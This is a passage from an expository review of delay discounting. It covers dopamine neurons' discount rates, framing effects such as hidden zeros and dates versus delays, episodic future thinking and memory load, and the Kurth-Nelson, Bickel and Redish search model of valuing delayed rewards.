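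Zarr and colleagues point out that although the scans show different areas following different discount rates, they don't show that each area discounts exponentially. A set of hyperbolic discounters with different values of k would produce a similar map, and their combined choices would also look roughly hyperbolic.

Animal studies have also found gradients. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, dopamine signals in rats had the longest time horizon in the lower striatum and the shortest in the upper outer part, roughly the reverse of the human map. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports a matching pattern in monkeys' midbrain. One neuron deep in the midbrain, near the midline, behaved as if it had a γ of 0.66, and one nearer the surface behaved as if γ were 0, so that it followed only the immediate reward. The human scans measured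 blood flow, not dopamine, which may explain the mismatch. The evidence that the brain uses a spread of rates is stronger than the evidence for any particular map of where they are.

### Neurons with their own discount rates

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded neurons in eight mice that had learned to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They measured how strongly each of 50 dopamine neurons fired just after the odour. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

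An exponential curve fit the individual neurons better than a hyperbola did. The fitted γ averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This spread makes the neurons' average value after a long delay much higher than the value at the average γ. After 9.375 seconds, a neuron with a γ of 0.56 discounts a reward to 0.4% of its value, while two neurons one standard deviation either side, at 0.35 and 0.77, discount it to 4.3% on average.

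Kurth-Nelson and Redish predicted that individual neurons would each discount exponentially at their own rate, but the exponential fits the neurons' responses only slightly better than the hyperbola. In the preprint, Masset and colleagues give the average gain in R² as 0.015, and they had each neuron's responses to only four delays. In 2008, Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz found that single neurons in monkeys seemed to discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues object that the earlier study used unexpected rewards as its zero delay. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to surprises, so this would exaggerate the early drop in the curve.

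In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, published at about the same time, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) also found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how they discount delay. They proposed a learning method in which neurons differ in their sensitivity to both the size and the delay of a reward, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards and times. Their data came from 43 identified neurons in six animals, so the two studies together rest on fewer than a hundred cells.

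Estimates of how steeply these neurons discount future rewards differ between studies. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, put the γ in Sousa and colleagues' data at about 0.9 per second. At that rate, a delay of 6.6 seconds halves a reward's value, compared with 1.2 seconds at Masset and colleagues' average.

Campbell and colleagues also found a possible source of the differences between neurons. They used light to switch on a group of cells in the striatum that influence dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst at the start, a dip at the end and slightly reduced activity in between. The reduced activity matches a temporal-difference learner's error while value holds steady. That error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1, so the size of the reduction gives an estimate of γ, which came to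 0.53 per second. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the balance between the excitatory and inhibitory parts of the response sets the discount factor. If that balance varies between neurons, the discount rate would too, but their experiment measured only the overall discount factor.

### Does a neuron keep its rate?

The micro-agent model gives each learner a fixed γ. To test whether each neuron also has a fixed γ, Masset and colleagues used a second task, in which mice watched a virtual corridor move past for about seven seconds before they got water. Many dopamine neurons increase their firing during an approach like this. Firing rose significantly towards the reward in 53 of the 90 neurons they recorded and fell in 32.

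Different discount factors could explain both. If the value of the mouse's position rises from 5 to 10 in one second, a neuron with a γ of 0.9 has a prediction error of 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, one with a γ of 0.5 has an error of zero, and one with a γ of 0.3 has an error of −2. Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's γ from the shape of its ramp. The estimates from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45 across the 43 neurons recorded in both. The researchers conclude that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among the neurons, is a property of the cell.

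The correlation is moderate, and the recordings in the two tasks were made on the same day. The estimate from the corridor also depends on what produces ramps, which is disputed. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave nine mice sugar water shortly after an eight-second tone. Dopamine ramped up during the tone only if the pitch changed steadily as the reward approached and the gap between trials was short, about 8 seconds on average. The ramps disappeared when the average gap was 55 seconds. These changes appeared on the first day of each new schedule, and within a schedule, a longer gap tended to weaken the ramp on the next trial. A virtual corridor gave the same result, though the change took longer.

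Floeder and colleagues explain this with a theory in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. How far back they look depends on how often events happen, so frequent events shorten the memory and produce ramps. On this account, ramps depend as much on the pace of the task as on the neuron.

Both findings could be true. Floeder and colleagues measured the total dopamine released in one area, which could come from neurons with different but fixed rates. A slower schedule might also change the value of each position, or which neurons take part. But Floeder and colleagues' result weakens the claim that a neuron's rate is fixed, because Masset and colleagues didn't vary the pace of their tasks. The odour experiment is safer evidence for a spread of rates, since it doesn't rely on ramps.

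Masset and colleagues' analysis also leaves untested the micro-agent model's assumption that each learner keeps its own table of values. As the previous section showed, averaging gives a hyperbola over a chain of states only if each learner does so. The main corridor analysis assumed that all the neurons share one set of values, but a version with separate values gave similar results, so the recordings don't yet show which arrangement the brain uses.

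### What else a spread of rates could be for

A brain might have many discount rates without using them to discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues argue that having many rates makes it possible to work out when a reward will come. A learner with a γ of 0.9 assigns a value of 8.1 both to a reward of 10 two seconds away and to a reward of 9 one second away. Adding a second learner with a γ of 0.5 distinguishes the two rewards, because it values the first at 2.5 and the second at 4.5. The ratio between the learners' values depends only on the delay. Masset and colleagues used this idea to work out the promised delays from their recordings of the neurons' responses to the odours.

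Another reason to use many discount rates comes from artificial agents. The Atari-playing agents of Fedus and colleagues often did better with many horizons even without hyperbolic discounting. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. It learned with several discount factors and chose among them as it played, instead of averaging them. In Masset and colleagues' simulated maze, an agent with little experience made the best choice at most 83% of the time with one discount factor and 94% with two. A short horizon lets the agent ignore distant noise when the reward is near, but it needs a long one when the reward is far away. These results show that a range of discount rates can help a learner that never shows a preference reversal, though they are not evidence about animals.

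### From neurons to choices

The mice in Masset and colleagues' experiments made no choices, because they got water whatever they did. The closest thing to a measure of their preferences was how eagerly they licked before the water arrived. The researchers estimated discounting from the licking and found no correlation with the neurons' discounting.

The micro-agent model requires a link between neurons and behaviour, and this study didn't find one. That is not strong evidence against the model, in which an animal's choices depend on the whole mix of rates and not on any one neuron. With 50 neurons from eight mice, most animals contributed too few to estimate their mix. Licking may also reflect when a mouse expects the water more than how much it values it. Sousa and colleagues came closer to finding a link, since the reward times they worked out from the neurons' activity were correlated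 with the animals' anticipatory behaviour. This is evidence that the brain uses the neurons' information about timing, but not that it uses their average to choose between rewards.

The discount rates of these neurons are also hard to reconcile with behaviour. The rats described earlier, with a k of about 0.08 per second, valued food delayed by 12 seconds at about half its immediate value. An equal average of the two neurons with γs of 0.35 and 0.77 would value it at about 2%. The comparison is rough, because the neurons came from mice waiting for a reward signalled by an odour, while the rats were pressing levers. But if neurons like these did determine choices between levers, the most patient ones would need much more weight than the others.

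Diet experiments in people come closest to a causal test. According to Kurth-Nelson and Redish, extra tryptophan in the diet slowed people's discounting and increased activity in the parts of the striatum associated with slow discounting. Both effects would be expected if tryptophan brought more slow-discounting micro-agents into the vote. But tryptophan affects serotonin throughout the brain, and the scans would look the same if people became more patient for some other reason and their striatal activity changed as a result.

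Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher have argued that the brain gives each reward a single, hyperbolically discounted value, rather than using many discount rates. In their 2007 brain scans, activity followed each person's own discount curve. That result fits a single value, but it doesn't rule out many discount rates, because a scan adds up the activity of many neurons, and the sum of many exponential responses would follow the same curve.

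## Why do wording, attention and imagination change how steeply people discount?

A person's patience can change from one question to the next, but whatever mix of discount rates their brain uses is unlikely to change that quickly. Researchers have made people more patient without changing the amounts or waiting times, by stating that each option pays $0 at the other time, giving a date instead of a delay, or reminding them of a coming event.

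These shifts can coexist with stable differences between people. Peters and Büchel, in *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making*, describe pathological gamblers who made choices both in a gambling setting and away from it. Nearly all the gamblers discounted more steeply in the gambling setting, but those who were most impatient in one setting were usually the most impatient in the other (correlation 0.88).

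The evidence is strongest for the effect of stating the zeros explicitly, which replications with more than 2,000 people have reproduced. Many independent experiments also support the effect of using dates and the difference between delaying a reward and speeding it up. The evidence for imagining the future is weaker, because most of the studies are small and participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. The evidence that mental resources affect discounting is the weakest.

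### Stating the zeros

In a typical question in this research, people choose between $4.30 today and $7.50 in 22 days. In the explicit-zero version, the options are "US$4.3 today and US$0 in 22 days" and "US$0 today and US$7.5 in 22 days".

Discounting models predict the same choice in both versions, because $0 is worth nothing at any delay. A hyperbolic chooser with a k above 0.034 per day takes the $4.30 in both, and one with a lower k waits in both.

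Gross, Magen and Dweck, in *The Hidden-Zero Effect* (2008), compared choices worded with and without explicit zeros in two groups of people recruited through online advertisements. One group chose between hypothetical sums and the other between real ones. In both groups, the explicit zeros led to fewer impulsive choices.

The versions in the original study differed by 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for an effect of wording. Dang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Beauty of the Zero*, found the effect in all three of their studies, with 2,440 people in total, but it averaged 0.52 standard deviations. In *Stuck in Time*, with 599 people, explicit zeros reduced the discounting of both gains and losses but accounted for only 1.2% to 2.4% of the variation between people, which corresponds to an effect of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

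The effect doesn't always appear. When 201 online workers answered Kirby's 27 questions both with and without the zeros, the zeros made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that seeing both versions had weakened the effect. But *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, a small brain-stimulation study, found the effect when the same people answered both versions.

*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counted 26 experiments that changed how rewards were described, and 25 of them reduced discounting. This count probably overstates how reliably the zeros reduce discounting, because experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published and the 26 include experiments that made other changes, such as offering $11.72 instead of $11.00.

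### Attention to the later date

Gross and colleagues suggested two reasons for the effect. One is that the zeros turn each option into a sequence, and people like sequences that improve. Waiting becomes $0 followed by $7.50, while taking the money now becomes $4.30 followed by $0. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found something similar with dinners in 1993. Only 20% of people chose to have a fancy French dinner in two months rather than in one month, but many more did so when each option also mentioned dinner at home in the other month. The other possible reason is that the zeros remind people of what they give up.

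In 2011, Peter Radu and colleagues tested the sequence explanation by asking about past rewards. People discount the past as well as the future, as Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate point out, so a gain counts for less the longer ago it happened. Suppose someone is asked whether they would rather have received $50 an hour ago or $100 a year ago. With the zeros added, the recent option improves from $0 a year ago to $50 an hour ago, while the distant option declines from $100 to $0. If people prefer improvement, the zeros should push them towards the recent $50, making them discount the past more steeply. If the zeros work by drawing attention to the more distant time, they should make people discount the past less steeply, as they do with the future.

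Radu and colleagues found that the zeros also reduced discounting of the past. From four experiments, they concluded that temporal attention, or how much a chooser attends to the more distant time, explained the results better than a preference for improvement. They proposed a model in which the wording changes people's bias towards the present.

The larger sample in *Stuck in Time* gave the same result for past gains and past losses, and the sequence explanation again makes the wrong prediction for losses. Losing nothing a year ago and $50 an hour ago is a worsening sequence, so people who like improvement should prefer a larger loss in the distant past. The zeros instead made participants less willing to accept that larger loss.

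The weak point of the argument from past rewards is its assumption that people put the events in the order they happened. Someone who reads "$0 an hour ago and $100 a year ago" from left to right sees the amount go up, although it went down over time.

Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2016), in *The Value of Nothing*, avoided this problem by adding one zero at a time to a choice between $100 today and $150 in one year. In one version, the immediate option became "$100 today and $0 in one year", and in another, the delayed option became "$0 today and $150 in one year". If people like improving sequences, either zero should make them more patient, because the first makes the immediate option a declining sequence and the second makes the delayed option an improving one.

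Across eight studies, with real and hypothetical rewards, only the later zero (the one attached to the immediate option) made people more patient, and it worked as well alone as with the sooner zero. People also took substantially longer to choose when they saw the later zero, while the sooner zero had little or no effect on how long they took.

Read and colleagues conclude that people already notice that waiting means getting no money today, but pay too little attention to the fact that taking the money today means getting none later. This is close to the temporal attention account, but more specific. The ordinary question already mentions the later date, so seeing the date can't be enough to make people consider this. With the zero, people can also see that they will get nothing on that date if they take the money today.

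The later zero may affect only some people. In *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, researchers sorted participants by the model that best fitted their other choices. In one of the models, people weigh the total amount of money against the time it takes to receive it. Participants who fitted this model chose the patient option 18 percentage points more often with the later zero than with the sooner one. The zeros didn't affect those who fitted ordinary discounting, as discounting models predict. The sorting was rough, though, because it assigned people to a model on even slight evidence.

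### Dates instead of delays

In 2005, Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues reported that people discount less when a wait is described by its end date, such as "August 31", than when it is described by its length, such as "25 days". Several other teams have replicated this date/delay effect, and it has appeared with different amounts of money and units of time. It also appeared among the 201 online workers whom the zeros hadn't affected, most strongly in those who already discounted steeply. Stevens et al. (2021) describe a related effect of units, in which people prefer a cost stated per day to the same cost stated per month.

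One explanation is that a date seems closer than the equivalent delay. Until recently, the evidence for this came from two experiments in which one group rated the length of delays and another rated the length of time until dates, on scales such as "very short" to "very long". But separate groups may use such a scale differently, which can make comparisons between them misleading. In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (2026), Bröder and Krauß asked 98 people to rate one period each. Those who saw "3 h and 50 min" rated it longer than others rated "2 and a half days".

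Bröder and Krauß instead asked people to compare a date with a delay, without mentioning money. On 5 January, for example, a participant might have up to six seconds to say whether "21 days" or "January 29" was shorter. The date was 24 days away, so the correct answer was "21 days". In the first experiment, 140 people each made 90 comparisons, with delays ranging from 15% shorter to 15% longer than the time to the date. When the delay was 15% shorter, they still chose the date as shorter 51% of the time.

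Bröder and Krauß estimated from the answers that the two periods would seem equal at a ratio of 83%, so a delay of 83 days would seem as long as the wait until a date 100 days away. But this ratio was outside the range they had tested, and participants might simply have had a habit of picking the date.

The second experiment had 80 participants, who each made 120 comparisons over a wider range of ratios (55% to 145%). Half of them picked the longer period instead of the shorter one, so a habit of picking the date would have made dates seem longer in that group. Dates still seemed shorter in both groups, but the ratio was now 93%. Bröder and Krauß trust this figure more than the first experiment's. The two periods usually had to differ by about a quarter before participants could reliably tell which was shorter.

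A bias of this size would have a small effect on choices. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50. If the date makes the wait feel like 93 days, the $100 is worth $51.80, and if the wait feels like 83 days, it is worth $54.60. Under the hyperbolic formula, these changes have the same effect as reducing k by 7% or 17%. Bröder and Krauß say that researchers still need to test whether the bias is large enough to account for the whole date/delay effect.

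Dates may also change how people choose. In eye-tracking experiments by Kristof Keidel and colleagues, participants looked longer at the time information when it was given as a date, and compared the two options more directly. Brain areas associated with remembering and imagining events were also more active. These differences could result from dates seeming closer, or they could be separate causes of patience.

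### Delaying and speeding up

The wording of a question can also suggest which outcome is the normal one. In a 1988 study by Loewenstein, people who expected to receive a video recorder in a year said they would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately. Others, who expected to receive it immediately, said they would want an average of $126 to wait a year. Both amounts measure the value of having the recorder a year sooner, but the second is more than twice the first.

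Later experiments found the same asymmetry for both gains and losses. It was also one of the anomalies that Ruggeri and colleagues found in a minority of people in every country they tested. The asymmetry is therefore well supported, but discounting may not fully explain it. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, even when both happen immediately. The person who has to wait for the recorder is giving something up, so part of the gap between $54 and $126 could exist without any discounting.

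People asked to delay something tend to think first of reasons to have it now, while those who could speed it up tend to think first of reasons to wait. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) found the asymmetry when participants listed their reasons in this natural order, and removed it by making them reverse the order.

People also differ in how strongly the asymmetry affects them. Reeck et al. (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, found that the asymmetry was greater when people compared amount with amount and delay with delay, instead of considering one option at a time. Encouraging this kind of comparison made people substantially more patient, though most said it hadn't changed their behaviour.

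### Sensitivity to the length of a delay

Ebert and Prelec, who devised the constant-sensitivity formula, argued in 2007 that people's sensitivity to time is easy to change. According to *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, they found that people respond too little to the length of a delay, and that superficial changes in context alter how much they respond. Time pressure, for example, made people less sensitive to the length of the delay.

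In their formula, raising b, the sensitivity parameter, makes people more patient about near rewards and less patient about distant ones. Suppose a reward keeps 37% of its value after a year. If b rises from 0.5 to 1, the share left after 30 days rises from 75% to 92%, but the share left after 1,000 days falls from 19% to 6%. Researchers who test only short delays could therefore conclude that attention to time makes people more patient, while those who test long delays could conclude the opposite.

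This helps to explain why drawing attention to time doesn't always have the same effect. Thinking about how long a wait is may make it seem worse, while thinking about what will or won't happen at the end of it, as the later zero encourages, favours waiting. In eye-tracking studies, when experimenters make either the amounts or the delays stand out, people look at that information longer and give it more weight in their choices.

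### Imagining the future

Episodic future thinking means imagining a specific personal event in one's future, such as a friend's wedding in June. In a 2010 study, Peters and Büchel asked people to list events they had already planned, then showed short reminders of these events next to delayed rewards that would arrive at about the same time. People discounted the delayed rewards less steeply when they saw a reminder, particularly if it brought the event vividly to mind.

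Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters (2017), in *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, used the same method with 44 people aged 13 to 16. In an interview, each participant described events due in the next seven months. Someone who was going to visit an uncle in 42 days might later choose between €10 now and €25 in 42 days, with the words "Visit_Uncle" on the screen. In half of the 112 choices, a row of number signs replaced the reminder. The researchers told participants only that the reminders would help them tell the delays apart, and didn't ask them to imagine anything. Participants later received a gift card that depended on one of their choices.

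Discounting was less steep with the reminders, by 0.44 standard deviations. The average k was about 17% lower, so a reward would lose half its value in 65 days instead of 54. That is modest compared with the differences between people, whose k values ranged from about 0.001 to 0.57 per day in the ordinary condition.

Hu, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination*, asked more of their 22 adult participants, interviewing them in detail about the planned events and telling them to imagine each one as vividly as possible during the eight seconds the choice was on screen. This also reduced discounting. Other teams have found the effect in healthy adults, obese women and children, and people dependent on alcohol.

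Most of these studies are small, but together they make a fairly strong case that imagining future events reduces discounting. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (2022), Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 estimates from 48 articles, including many unpublished experiments, and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the imagined events were positive and vivid, and it remained after a correction for publication bias. Findings are mixed on whether the events have to be positive, and some studies have found that imagining neutral or even negative events also reduces discounting.

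The main objection is that participants may guess the aim of the experiment and try to help. A teenager who sees "Visit_Uncle" next to the delayed money in half of the questions could easily work out that the reminder is meant to make waiting more attractive. Jillian Rung and Gregory Madden made this objection in 2018, and it is serious because researchers can't hide the reminders from participants. Rösch and colleagues concluded that guessing was unlikely to explain the whole effect. Bromberg and colleagues' vague instructions also reduce the problem but don't remove it.

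In *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019) divided 250 people into four groups. One group imagined two future events, one remembered two past events, one imagined something different happening in the present, and one described their surroundings. Everyone then made ordinary choices, with no reminders, between an immediate reward and a later one of €40 or 40 chocolate bars. The four groups discounted about equally, so imagining the future had no overall effect.

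Ciaramelli and colleagues then looked only at the 88 people who had given at least one event the highest rating for vividness, or for attentiveness in the group that described the present. Among them, those who had imagined the future, remembered the past or imagined a different present each discounted less than those who had described the present. This suggests that detaching from the present might be enough to reduce discounting.

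This result is much weaker than the overall one. The 88 people were divided into groups of 16 to 25, and people who imagine things vividly may differ from others in ways unrelated to the experiment. Vividness was not related to discounting across the full sample, though it should have been if it were what mattered. The study doesn't show whether reminders work because they keep people thinking about the future when they choose or because they reveal the experimenter's aim. Either could explain why the effect disappeared without them.

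Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond questionnaires to impulsive eating and drinking. But Gray and MacKillop (2015), in *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*, reviewed several ways of reducing discounting, including episodic future thinking, and found that they work in the short term, but that it was still unclear whether they bring patients lasting benefits.

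### Memory load and memory training

Considering a distant reward might take mental effort, so people might become more impatient when their minds are occupied. In 2003, John Hinson, Tina Jameson and Paul Whitney had people do a memory task while choosing between sooner and later rewards. Estimated discount rates rose, and the researchers concluded that loading working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, makes people more impulsive.

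Ana Franco-Watkins, Harold Pashler and Timothy Rickard disagreed in 2006, arguing that the load had made people's choices more random and that random choices can look like impatience. Suppose someone prefers to wait in eight questions out of ten, but is so distracted that they answer half of the questions by chance. They will wait in about 6.5 out of ten, and their estimated k will rise although their preferences haven't changed. Someone who normally waits in two out of ten would wait in about 3.5 and appear more patient. Whether noise looks like impatience or patience therefore depends on which questions the experimenter asks.

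A good test would fit k and the consistency of choices separately, as Ballard and colleagues do, and would include questions that people usually answer impatiently. In 2010 Franco-Watkins and colleagues published further experiments under a title that states their conclusion, *Taxing Executive Processes Does Not Necessarily Increase Impulsive Decision Making*. But Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi reported in 2015 that people who had to memorise digits became more impatient about money. Memorising digits also made them worse at arithmetic, so they may have found it harder to work out what the later payment was worth. The dispute is still open, and any real effect on patience is probably small.

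If people become more impatient when their memory is busy, memory training might make them more patient. Warren Bickel and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 27 people in treatment for stimulant addiction. One group did memory exercises over several sessions, while a comparison group did similar exercises without the same demands on memory. Discount rates fell significantly in the trained group and did not change in the comparison group.

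The result was striking, but it came from about a dozen people in each group. The trained group also didn't improve on the other cognitive tests, which is odd if the training worked by strengthening memory in general. Olga Rass and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2015, with 56 people in methadone treatment who completed up to 25 sessions of either demanding or easy exercises. The demanding exercises improved some memory scores but didn't clearly change discounting. Similarly, in studies of memory training generally, people get better at the exercises they practise but improve little at anything else.

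## How does the search model of Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish explain these effects?

*A Theoretical Account of Cognitive Effects in Delay Discounting* (Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish, 2012) proposes a single explanation for most of these effects. It treats valuing a delayed reward as a mental search through possible futures. Searches often fail to reach outcomes far in the future, so delayed rewards lose value. Anything that makes a reward easier to find should make people more patient, even if the amounts and waiting times stay the same.

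### Three assumptions

The model assumes that people evaluate an outcome by searching for it, that an outcome's value is proportional to how easily the search finds it, and that nearer outcomes are usually easier to find.

The idea of a search comes partly from research on rats. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, normally fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 2007, Adam Johnson and Redish found that when a rat pauses at a choice point, the cells for places ahead of it, towards the feeders, can fire too. Kurth-Nelson takes this as a sign of a search, and notes that the ventral striatum, an area that responds to reward, is active at the same time. The recordings are good evidence that a rat can represent a place it hasn't reached yet, but weaker evidence about how a person considers $100 in a year, because the person is looking ahead through time and has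 no path to follow.

In the search model, a delayed reward loses value because some searches fail to find it. If 30 out of 100 searches find the reward, it is worth 30% of its immediate value. Most theories instead treat discounting as a separate step, in which a person thinks of a reward and then reduces its value because of the delay.

It is less obvious why people should value an outcome more when it is easier to find, and the model includes this only as an assumption. *The Vivid Present* (2017) suggests that this may be because people treat vivid outcomes as more certain. The search would then be a rough way of judging the unknown risks in Sozou's theory. It would sometimes mislead people, since some unlikely outcomes, such as winning the lottery, are easy to picture.

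The model also allows exceptions to the rule that nearer outcomes are easier to find. In January, a holiday booked for August may come to mind more readily than an ordinary Tuesday in March. A person could then value money due in August more than the same amount due in March. No discount function that always falls with delay can produce this preference.

### A particle on a plane

In the first of the paper's two simulations, the search is a particle that moves at random on a plane. It starts at a point that stands for the present, and its distance from the reward is the delay. The search succeeds if the particle comes within 0.5 units of the reward in 5,000 steps. Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish ran 1,000 searches and took the share that succeeded as the reward's value:

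V(D) = (searches that find a reward at distance D) / 1,000

The plane can also contain basins, which are hollows that draw the particle in. Movement on such a surface has the general form

x(t + 1) = x(t) − (slope of E at x(t)) + random step

Here x(t) is the particle's position after t steps and E is the height of the surface. On level ground the slope is zero, so the particle moves only by chance. On the side of a basin, the slope pushes the particle towards the bottom, and it pushes harder in a deeper basin.

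Suppose the ground is level and each step is 0.1 units long. After n steps, the particle is typically about 0.1 × √n units from its starting point, which is 7 units after 5,000 steps and 14 after 20,000. A search that lasts four times as long reaches only twice as far because the particle keeps turning back. The table gives the approximate chance of finding a reward in this example.

| Distance to reward | Found in 5,000 steps | Found in 20,000 steps |
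|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 15% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 11% |

The extra search time makes little difference to a near reward, which even a short search usually finds, but it makes a distant one about seven times easier to find. A longer search therefore produces slower discounting.

A wider basin around the reward has a similar effect. If the basin captures any particle that comes within 2 units, instead of 0.5, the chance of finding a reward 5 units away within 5,000 steps rises from 15% to about 37%.

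Basins elsewhere on the plane act as distractors and make discounting steeper, because a particle can get stuck in one until time runs out. If a search had a 10% chance of getting stuck for each unit of distance to the reward, distractors would stop 19% of searches for a reward 2 units away and 65% of searches for one 10 units away. Kurth-Nelson concludes that a mind with many distractors should be more impulsive, because each extra unit of distance is harder to cross.

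### A network that completes patterns

The second simulation uses a Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might recall a whole memory from part of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a set of units that are each either on (1) or off (0), with a weighted connection between every pair. From time to time, each unit adds up the weights of its connections to the units that are on, then switches on if the total is above zero and off if it is below zero.

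The weights store the memories. If V_i^s is the state of unit i in pattern s, the weight between units i and j is

T_ij = Σ_s (2V_i^s − 1)(2V_j^s − 1)

A pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if their states differ.

For example, suppose a network of four units stores only the pattern 1010. The weight is +1 between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. If the network starts at 1000, unit 3 switches on because its weight to unit 1, the only unit that is on, is +1. Units 2 and 4 stay off because their weights to unit 1 are −1. The network is now at 1010, and no unit will change again.

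Hopfield showed that every change in such a network lowers a quantity that he called the energy:

E = −½ × Σ T_ij V_i V_j (over all i and j that differ)

In the example, the energy E falls from 0 to −1. The energy is like the height of the ground in the first simulation. Each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a basin, and the network slides down from wherever it starts.

The distance between two states is the number of units that differ, so 1000 is a distance of 1 from 1010. Hopfield measured how recall depends on this distance in networks of 30 units that each stored five patterns. When the network started at a distance of five or less from a pattern, it reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. At greater distances the chance fell smoothly, to about 20% at a distance of 12.

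In the 2012 simulation, the network has 80 units, and one of its stored patterns represents the reward. The search starts from that pattern with some units flipped, and the number of flipped units represents the delay. The reward's value depends on how often the network recovers the original pattern. Increasing that pattern's contribution to the weights deepens its basin of attraction, so the network can recover it when more units are flipped.

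The simulated network stores 15 patterns in 80 units, and the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield estimated that recall fails badly once the number of patterns exceeds about 15% of the number of units, which would be 12 patterns for 80 units. When he tested 15 patterns in 100 units, the network failed to stay on about half of them even when it started there. The 2012 network has even more patterns per unit, so its discount curve depends heavily on how many other memories the modeller puts in.

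The network also limits how long a delay can be. With 40 of the 80 units flipped, the starting state is no more like the reward's pattern than a random state would be. With more flips, it gets closer to the pattern with every unit reversed, which Hopfield's rule tends to make stable too. Forty flips are therefore the longest meaningful delay, but the model doesn't specify whether that is a month or ten years.

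### From searches to patience

Kurth-Nelson links each feature of the simulations to something that researchers can change or measure.

| Change in the search | What it stands for | Effect on discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper basin around the reward | A vividly imagined personal event, or a question that draws attention to the later date | Slower |
| Longer search | More working memory, a higher IQ or less competing mental work | Slower |
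| More basins elsewhere | Distracting thoughts | Faster |

Reminders of future events fit the model best. A visit to an uncle and a payment due on the same day are equally far from the present, so a search that finds the visit is also close to the money. This could explain why the event doesn't have to involve money. In *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, imagining future events reduced discounting in 20 of the 24 experiments that tested it. On this account, a reminder of something due in a different month should help much less, because it would draw the search to the wrong place.

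In this account, explicit zeros work through temporal attention. Writing "$0 in 22 days" beside the immediate reward makes people attend to the later date, which deepens the basin at that date. The same idea could apply to past rewards if people search their memories for them, since distant memories are also harder to find.

The search model has more difficulty explaining the experiments of Read and colleagues, because only the zero attached to the immediate option made people more patient. The model would have to assume that reading "$0 in one year" makes that date easier to find than reading "$150 in one year" does. It also cannot accommodate Read and colleagues' explanation, that people overlook what they give up later by taking the money now, because the model represents only how easily each reward comes to mind.

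In the model, search time represents a person's mental resources in general. Someone who is memorising digits has less capacity left for searching, so distant rewards lose the most value. Someone whose memory has improved through training should find distant rewards more often.

This account could also be consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether memory load makes people more impatient or only makes their choices more random. Shorter searches would make people more impatient, and fewer searches would make their choices more random. If a search finds a reward half the time, someone who makes 100 searches will nearly always find it between 40 and 60 times. Someone who makes only ten will find it between three and seven times about 90% of the time, so the same reward could easily seem worth 30% of its immediate value one time and 70% another. The simulations used 1,000 searches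 to get a steady average, but a person answering a question in a few seconds presumably makes far fewer.

Kurth-Nelson, Bickel and Redish knew about the experiments on imagined events and memory when they designed the model, so its agreement with those results isn't independent evidence for it. The model also doesn't obviously explain every effect of wording. People want much more money to delay a reward than they would pay to speed it up, and the search model could produce this only if the question's wording changes where the search starts or which basin is deeper. Similarly, describing a reward's timing with a date instead of a delay could deepen its basin or place it closer, and the model is consistent with either.

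### What the model predicts

Since a search can't find a reward more than 100% of the time, the benefit of a reminder should depend on how likely the search is to succeed without it. Suppose each moment of searching has a 2% chance of finding the reward, and a vivid reminder doubles this to 4%.

| Moments of searching | Found without reminder | Found with reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
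| 10 | 18% | 34% | 15 |
| 25 | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 50 | 64% | 87% | 23 |
| 200 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |

Reminders should therefore help people with moderate resources the most, and do little for those who would have found the reward anyway. For the same reason, they should make little difference to rewards due very soon. They should also reduce the effect of distraction. If a distracting task cuts the search from 200 moments to 50, the reward loses about a third of its value without a reminder and about an eighth with one.

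Researchers could test this by giving people reminders and a memory task in the same experiment, at several delays. A study that tests only one delay, or only people with excellent memories, could miss the pattern. The prediction is also hard to refute without a separate measure of how far a person can search, because a small effect of reminders could mean that the person finds either nearly everything or almost nothing.

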